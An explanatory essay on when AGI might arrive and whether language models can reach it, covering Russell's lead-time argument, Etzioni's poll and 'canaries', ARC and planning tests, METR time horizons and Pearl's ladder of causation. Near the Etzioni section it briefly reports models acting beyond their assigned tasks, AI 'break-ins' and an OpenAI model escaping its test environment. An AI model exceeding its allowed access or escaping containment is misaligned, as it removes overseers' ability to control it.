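Russell concludes that safety work should begin before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he compares the situation to an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, arguing that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defense.

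This argument does not show that AGI is near. If breakthroughs are hard to foresee, an expert who predicts one next year deserves as much suspicion as an expert who rules it out. People on Russell's side of the debate have often said that AGI may not be near. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start anyway because they thought the research would take several decades. Dafoe and Russell also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the subject, saying that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close.

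### How early is early enough

A simple model shows how a distant danger can justify work now. Suppose the decisive idea has the same small chance λ of arriving in every year, and the safety work takes T years from today. The chance that the idea comes first is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where e^(−λT) is the chance of going T years without the idea. With λ at 2% and T at 20 years, P is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

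| Yearly chance of the idea | 5 years of safety work | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 86% |

Someone who accepts the 2% figure expects to wait 50 years on average and sees an even chance that the idea is more than 34 years away. Such a person doesn't think AGI is imminent, but the figure still implies a one-in-three chance of being caught unprepared. Waiting ten years to start preparing would raise that chance to 45%.

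The model overstates the risk in one respect, because it ignores the time needed to turn an idea into a working system. If that took about nine years, as it did for nuclear power, the safety researchers would finish too late only if the idea came within the first eleven years. That lowers the risk from 33% to about 20%. But AI would probably take less than nine years, because software doesn't require uranium or building a reactor.

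In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that researchers can do the safety work before they know what the idea is. In 1934 nobody could have designed control rods for a uranium reactor, because nobody knew that uranium was the right element. If half of the 20 years of safety work can't begin until the idea arrives, ten years of work will remain at that point, however late it comes. Starting early would still help, but the world would also need a way to delay the technology until the rest was done.

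People who think AGI is close reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If the breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is a 98% chance that it arrives before a 20-year program finishes, so starting today isn't enough. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, therefore proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the model, this amounts to lowering λ, the yearly chance of a breakthrough, because T, the length of the program, will not shrink.

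The argument assumes that AGI still requires a decisive new idea. If existing language models need only more computing power and data to become AGI, progress may be steady enough to extrapolate, and the events of 1933 are a poor guide to it. The analogy fits Russell's view because he doubts that language models will become AGI.

### Breakthroughs that never came

Russell picked the 1933 episode knowing how it ended. A fair test would also include breakthroughs that people confidently expected and did not get, and nuclear physics has examples. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from the 1920s, describes a popular hope that atoms would soon do all the world's work. Rutherford told the interviewer he doubted it, and he remained right until the first nuclear reactor ran in 1942.

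In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, described some of the AI advances that raised hopes of human-level intelligence but did not lead to it. In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and some people thought human-level intelligence must be close. Later they had similar hopes for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and for explanation-based learning, which generalizes from a single worked example.

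So we cannot use the episode to estimate how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a possibility. That would require a large collection of dismissals, including the forgotten ones that turned out to be correct, and nobody seems to have assembled one for AI. The same problem affects Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Physicists, for example, are right to call perpetual motion impossible. *Book Review* (2020), a discussion of *Human Compatible*, applies Clarke's rule to Russell half in jest.

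The false alarms are a reason to choose a lower λ, but even cutting it from 2% to 0.5% a year leaves about a 10% chance that the idea arrives before 20 years of work are finished. To reject Russell's conclusion, a skeptic has to claim that the yearly chance is close to zero, and the history of dismissals counts against that claim. Russell found one such claim in a report on AI's future from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, which said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." He objected that the report offered no evidence for this, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

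Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who helped found Google's main neural network project, made a more modest objection. He said that worrying about AI turning evil is a bit like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the problem is. He also thinks the comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He considers a closer parallel to be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

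Russell has the stronger argument. Ng's joke depends on the Martian problem being both remote and easy to handle when it comes, and he gave no reason to think that AI's dangers will be easy to handle. He also misdescribes the worry by using the word "evil", since it is about competent machines with the wrong objectives.

### The 2016 poll and the reply

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honor for long and significant contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the head counts follow:

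| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that about 92% of the respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge reprinted comments from some of the Fellows, one of whom wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." The headline of Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

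Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine. Their main complaint was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and then treated every date more than 25 years away as a judgment that there was no need to worry. Russell objected as one of the 54 people who had chosen "more than 25 years." By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, we should also ignore climate change. They added that he could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

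They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger in a survey. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad." This is weaker support than it sounds, because only "extremely bad" refers to existential catastrophe. The total could include respondents who feared only mass unemployment.

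Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

Etzioni's response of November 2, 2016, was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was glad both sides agreed that claims about risk should rest on data and that the press had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote of the remaining differences only that "time will tell." He did not explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger.

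Etzioni's poll cannot distinguish a Fellow who was nearly certain of a long wait from one who merely thought it more likely than not. Under the lead-time model, a Fellow who put the yearly chance of superintelligence at 2% would have a best guess of about 35 years and would tick "more than 25 years," while still giving a 39% chance to its arriving sooner. The poll's four boxes gave the Fellow no way to report that chance.

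A later survey did ask about human extinction. Half of the researchers who answered put the chance that AI causes it, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected in the article that asking the question this way itself promotes the idea of an existential threat.

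The Fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. Only six of them chose the next window, which runs to 2041, but expectations have moved a long way since. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. These experts are a selected group, and their views are no substitute for a new poll of the Fellows.

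### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni made a better argument, this one against the assumption that the idea is equally likely to come in any year. He proposed looking for abilities that AI would have to acquire well before it reached the human level. He called them "canaries," after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. He considered the danger hypothetical until AI acquires one of these abilities, and wrote that there would then be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never be allowed to do.

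*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a point-by-point reply that appeared on the forum LessWrong soon afterwards, points out that Etzioni gave no reason to think there would be ample time. It compares him to someone who wants to cut the budget for pandemic preparedness because a local outbreak will always come first. It adds that researchers cannot wait for a warning before finding out which of today's research paths leads to machines that people can make safe, because that knowledge is most useful while there is still a choice of paths.

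Etzioni objected that the general demand for early preparation is a version of Pascal's wager. The wager says one should believe in God, however small the chance that he exists, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. The objection is fair against people who say the probability doesn't matter, but it doesn't apply to someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 33%. People buy insurance against house fires, which are far less likely than that.

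The canaries themselves can now be checked. He named four.

Conversation is the clearest case. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. He said that a substantive dialogue with such a system on a rich topic would count as a dead canary. Any leading chatbot can now hold such a dialogue and answer his question about the trophy.

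It is harder to say whether self-driving cars have met Etzioni's standard. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared for, and they can ask remote staff for help. Etzioni wanted human-level driving, which most people would take to include driving on an unfamiliar road in bad weather. His standard for an AI doctor has also been partly met. Language models have matched or beaten physicians at diagnosis in tests, including some with simulated patients, but he asked for something near a doctor's full range of work.

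The canary, or warning sign, that Etzioni found most interesting was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. He compared machine learning in 2020 to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents have caught and chewed. AI agents can now design machine learning experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next one, and Croxton describes AI speeding up research in a way that could be self-reinforcing. But a person usually still decides what the research is for, and Etzioni's example of human learning began with the learner's own motive. He could therefore reasonably say that this warning sign has only partly appeared.

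By Etzioni's own rule, one warning sign is enough, so the time to prepare has come. Aaronson, too, has said that the awaited warning signs have arrived. How quickly they came is relevant to the dispute with Russell. In December 2014 Etzioni pointed out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test (*It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, University of Washington, 2014). Within five years a program from his own institute scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade exam. In October 2020 he said nobody would want to rely on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-4 did well on it in March 2023.

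These cases suggest that one expert's sense of how far away a breakthrough is makes a poor basis for a schedule, but they don't show that warning signs are useless. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more systematic method. They ask a range of experts which milestones matter and have them diagram how these depend on one another, so that people can watch for the earliest.

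Etzioni has not become an alarmist. Early in 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were powerful but "still tools," and a long way from being reliable. His practical advice has changed more than his outlook. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in July both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks they had been given. In his GeekWire column, *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni called that summer's AI break-ins entirely predictable. He argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one and that developers should limit what an agent can access.

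In October Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner on extinction risk. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed over whether an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. In 2020 Etzioni had expected to have plenty of time to set such limits after early warning signs appeared, but he now wants them in place for the systems people already use.

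## Whether language models can lead to general intelligence

In his analogy with 1933, Russell assumes that AGI still needs a new idea. Several cognitive scientists think it does, arguing that language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires and that more data and computing power will not supply them.

### Four missing abilities

Gary Marcus has argued this the longest, starting with a toy example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A small neural network learns to copy binary numbers, but it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0. When given the odd number 1111, it outputs 1110. Each output digit has its own adjustable connections, and those for the last digit have learned only to produce a 0. A person who saw the same examples would grasp the rule "copy the input" and apply it to any number. Researchers call the network's mistake a failure outside the training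 distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those it learned from.

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning. One was that it does not separate causes from correlations, a point that Judea Pearl has made mathematically. Another was its trouble with compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, which lets anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understand "the cat chased the dog."

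Critics also say that language models have no stable world model, an internal record of what exists and how actions change it. A language model without one might describe a chess game fluently and then move a piece its opponent has already captured. It would also plan unreliably, because planning requires working out what each step will change before choosing the next.

Marcus's remedy is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which combines a neural network with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he warned that the steady gains from making networks bigger were an observed pattern that might stop at any time.

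These are all claims about how the models work, so a high test score does not refute them. A model can score well because its training data contained similar questions, or because the test can be solved with a shortcut.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell's group has looked for such shortcuts using puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the group's own collection of easier puzzles, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside." Each concept appears in many forms, so a solver who has grasped it should manage all of them.

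In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of these puzzles, while people, given three attempts at each, solved about nine in ten. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) concluded that a large gap remained between GPT-4 and people in basic abstract reasoning. A year later OpenAI tried o3, a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering. An early version scored 88% on a set of the original ARC puzzles at its most expensive setting. The best entry in that year's ARC competition had scored about 54% on a similar set.

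In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether such models use the rules that the puzzles' designers had in mind. They gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to three reasoning models, which had to produce both the new grid and a rule in words. One team member judged each rule and a second reviewed the judgment. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

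| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each color. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by color digit, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

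When the models were given pictures instead of digits, o3's accuracy fell to 29%, though it produced the intended rule in 40% of cases. So a score can also understate a model's ability to abstract.

The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. People saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts if they worked from digits. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were shortcuts, the figure for people would be about a quarter, close to o3's. Most were probably just badly written, but the true gap may be smaller than 27% for o3 against 7% for people. Most of o3's correct answers did rest on the intended rule, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models cannot abstract at all.

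*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against that view. The team, which included two researchers from the 2025 study, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and tried them on models that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids, but no model solved all ten grids for more than 24% of the puzzles.

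The model's correct answers cluster on certain puzzles, although the result looks like a failure to grasp rules. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). On some puzzles it has found a rule that it applies reliably, and on others at most part of one.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that activity inside the models grouped puzzles by the operation they required, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles otherwise had little in common. These groupings are the kind of stable abstraction that critics said models lacked. They did not match the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside," so Mitchell's narrower claim that models abstract differently from people still stands.

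### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the AAAI, has tested language models on planning since 2022. Many of his test problems come from Blocksworld, in which the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. In a variant called Mystery Blocksworld, he changes the names, so that "attack" might mean "pick up," but keeps the logic the same. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

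Until 2024 the best language models solved around 60% of the plain problems and under 5% of the renamed ones, which suggests that they relied on familiar wording. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but only 24% of a set of longer ones. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) paired o1 with a separate program that checks every plan. The checker rejects any plan that doesn't work, so every plan the pair returns is correct.

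Planning problems with scrambled names were the best evidence that language models cannot plan, but one new generation of models went from solving almost none of them to solving half. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard problems, and that scrambled names hurt it less than they had hurt earlier models. Kambhampati also argued that a language model on its own cannot guarantee a correct plan, which remains true however well the model scores.

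Marcus prefers a different test, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he returns to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, which found that reasoning models could solve the puzzle with a few disks but failed completely with more. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, but ten disks (1,023 moves) only 36% of the time. So a model may fail with more disks even if it has the right method. The same models could also write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Marcus could reply that this supports his view, since the program is a conventional algorithm and does what the network could not.

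### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, who had also surveyed 475 people. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

This figure is weaker evidence than the skeptics who often cite it suppose. About 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, according to van der Weij, and The Decoder adds that just over half were North American. "Current AI approaches" could mean language models or everything researchers were doing at the time. TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to existing models. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were arriving, so respondents may have disagreed about whether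 those models counted as current.

The question also gave no time frame. A researcher who thought AGI required one more good idea should have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected AGI by 2030 or in 2200. The survey shows that most of these researchers thought something was missing, but it gives little evidence of how long they expected it would take to find.

### What systems have done since

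METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

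The individual figures are rough, because few tasks are that long and METR sometimes has to guess how long a person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model in early 2026. But errors of that size could not account for an increase from one hour to something like a day.

Progress in mathematics has been more striking. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a writer who posts as djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Most of the results were not counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases.

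On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried, and 63% of those solutions were complete. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Specialists who worked through the proof told Quanta Magazine that it joined known ideas in a way nobody had expected but introduced no new concepts (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and guessed that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

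Less than two months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had developed with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), two organizations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed all 17 million lines within a day.

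It is hard to see how a system could do this without combining familiar ideas in new ways, so the strong form of the claim about compositionality is wrong, at least within mathematics.

### Are these still language models?

Skeptics answer that the systems behind these results are no longer language models in the sense they criticized. Companies train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let them search, run programs and use proof checkers. Marcus sees this as vindication. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) had already cited two of Google DeepMind's mathematical systems as support for his view. One of them, AlphaGeometry, pairs a language model that suggests useful lines and points with a conventional program that works out the logical consequences.

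The symbolic parts contribute more in some cases than in others. In the ConceptARC study, access to the programming language Python raised o3's score on pictures from 6% to 29% but made no real difference on text. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete certificate from the proof checker Lean. The rest had not been fully checked by any proof checker. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The network seems to have supplied most of the ideas in these results, and Lean, where it was used, served to confirm them. These results favor the view, argued by Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022, that networks can learn to manipulate symbols without engineers building in the machinery.

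In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AI could not have produced it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. He adds that a true AGI would not have needed this guidance. His argument is fair for this proof, but months of expert guidance are not always necessary. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

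An estimate of P(AGI by T) depends little on whether language models or the tools added to them deserve the credit for progress so far, because it covers every route to AGI, including hybrids. If language models needed tools and checkers to get this far, companies have already added them, so doubts about language models on their own no longer apply to the systems people are building.

### Checkable answers and reliability

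The skeptics' better reply is that mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A company can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Nobody can do that for choosing a research direction or running a hospital. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

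METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

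Reliability is the other weakness. A time horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Suppose its chance of going wrong is the same in every hour of work, a pattern that the philosopher Toby Ord found to fit METR's earlier data fairly well. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/27), which gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
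|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

Agents do worse on ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. The formula predicts a success rate of at least 90% on tasks of two to four hours, but OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks of that length that its staff gave them. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's agents manage in practice. However, OpenAI's figure had doubled since March, when it was 23%.

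### How the predictions have fared

Marcus wrote in July 2024 that generative AI would "soon flame out," though he added that it would not disappear completely. He was wrong about what the technology could do. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a "wall" is harder to judge because he gave no date or measure. If he meant that progress would stall, he was wrong within a year. But the claim is defensible if he meant that making networks bigger would not be enough, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer.

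He has also made testable predictions. In 2022 he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. The word "arbitrary" gives him some room to defend this prediction, but after the Riemann proof it already looks wrong, three years early. His prediction that AI would not be able to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much more likely to hold.

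The skeptics expected language models to remain unreliable, and Marcus expected companies to combine them with symbolic tools. Both predictions have held up well. The claim that language models cannot lead to AGI is still untested, and it may remain so without a date and agreed definitions of "language model" and "AGI". METR's judgment tasks are more useful because skeptics can predict when, if ever, a model will design a test that METR's staff would want to use.

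## Judea Pearl on causal reasoning, AGI and danger

Judea Pearl also doubts that language models will lead to AGI. He argues from a mathematical result about what anyone can learn from data, whereas Marcus and Mitchell argue mostly from how the models behave on tests. Since 2023 Pearl has also feared what AGI would do if it were developed another way.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives each level its own notation:

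| Level | Notation | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y ∣ x) | How likely is y in the cases where we see x? |
| Intervention | P(y ∣ do(x)) | How likely would y be if someone made x happen? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | Given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how likely would y have been under x? |

Pearl's barometer example, from The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, shows why the "do" is necessary. When the needle drops, a storm is more likely, so P(storm ∣ low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause a storm, so P(storm ∣ do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of one.

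Confusing the two can lead a patient to choose the wrong treatment. In 1986 Charig and colleagues compared ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery (A) and a newer procedure through a small puncture (B). These were the success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
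| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

B has the better overall rate, yet A does better on small stones and also on large ones. The reason is that A was the usual treatment for large stones, which are harder to treat, so its overall rate suffers from its difficult patients. To find out what would happen if everyone got A, we have to weight each stone size by its share of all 700 patients, which is 51% small and 49% large. Pearl's formula for this, with z standing for stone size, is

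P(success ∣ do(A)) = Σ P(success ∣ A, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

- For A: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%
- For B: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

The treatments have now swapped places, but the calculation is right only if stone size, and nothing else, influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the rows of the table instead recorded something that the treatment itself changes, such as the patient's blood pressure a week later, and doctors had assigned the treatments at random, then moving more patients into the healthier group would be part of B's effect, and the overall rates of 78% and 83% would be the ones to trust. Every number in the table would be the same, so the reader has to know from another source that stone size was determined before treatment.

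Answering counterfactual questions takes more information than even a perfect experiment can provide. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug that saves every patient with a natural resistance to a disease and kills everyone else. Giving it to the whole population would cut survival from 40% to 25%, so it would fail a trial. But doctors in the example prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have. The trial's averages could not have revealed that the doctors chose well. Among the patients they left untreated, the drug would have saved only about 2% of those who died and killed about 89% of those who survived.

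### The hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these gaps are almost universal. They describe any system by a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, showing how its value depends on other variables and on outside influences. The model also includes the probabilities of those influences. To represent do(x), they replace the equation for X with the constant x. With the complete model, one can answer questions at all three levels, but the theorem concerns someone who has only the data it generates.

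In one of their examples, a quarter of a population take a treatment and recover, a quarter take it and don't, a quarter go without it and recover, and a quarter go without it and don't. Treatment and recovery look unrelated, and the treatment may have no effect. But it is also possible that everyone in the last group would have recovered with the treatment, while nobody else's outcome depends on it. If everyone took it, half would recover if it has no effect, and three quarters would recover in the other case. Both cases produce the same records, so collecting more of them would not help us tell which is true.

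Similarly, experiments can't answer every counterfactual question. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. No one can tell from a trial which is true, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

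According to the theorem, data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. Here "almost never" means with probability zero when a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. There are exceptions between interventions and counterfactuals, for instance when one variable copies another, but none between association and intervention.

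*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for some simple systems of n yes-or-no variables, a person who knows every association still needs extra information to specify what interventions would do, and the number of bits needed grows as n². With a thousand variables, that is on the order of a million bits, and passive data supply none of them. But a million bits is roughly the text of a short book, so people who had the information could write it down.

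The theorem guarantees only that some causal questions cannot be answered from lower-level data alone, and many others may still be answerable. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since a few assumptions about the system are often enough to answer higher-level questions with lower-level data. The kidney-stone calculation did this with one assumption about stone size.

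### What Pearl concluded about language models

In 2018 Pearl thought the ladder implied a limit on machine learning. He placed deep learning at the level of association, alongside textbook curve-fitting, because it finds patterns in the data it receives. A better objective would not lift it above that level, and neither would more data, because nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data." He concluded that human-level AI would need a model of causes.

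ChatGPT and GPT-4 made Pearl reconsider. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with his co-author Mackenzie (2023), he said he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text." He had given ChatGPT a puzzle from their book, in which a captain signals two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held his fire. ChatGPT first replied that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

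That was too strong, because the theorem still holds. The mistake is to assume that a language model has only associations to learn from. The sentence "smoking causes cancer" carries information about interventions, and so does any report of a clinical trial. Pearl was more exact on The Peterman Pod, where he said that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder" because people have already put higher-level information into the text. A LessWrong reader had made the same point about the 2023 interview in a comment on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, saying that Pearl had changed his account of what language models learn from but not his framework.

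In January 2026, Pearl told the podcaster Sam Harris that language models had not brought AGI much closer. He said they summarize models of the world that people wrote down and don't discover such models themselves. For example, a language model that answers a question about a treatment draws on interpretations of hospital data by doctors who already knew a good deal about the disease. Pearl calls language models a step, but thinks AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. He spoke of "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up," according to the transcript of *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Making Sense with Sam Harris, 2026).

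### Does the theorem limit scaling?

The theorem alone doesn't show that scaling cannot reach AGI. That conclusion also requires the premise that larger models will keep receiving only information from the lowest level of the ladder of causation, which Pearl gave up in 2023. More text includes more reports of experiments. Pearl can correctly reply that these reports contain only what people have already found out, including their mistakes, but that objection no longer concerns the ladder.

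The theorem also applies to people, so a child who only watched the world would face the same gap as a machine. According to Pearl, children cross it because they are born with a causal template, which they update, and an urge to play with things until they understand them. Evolution supplied the template. If people needed help from outside their own observations, getting some from a library is hardly a special failing in a machine.

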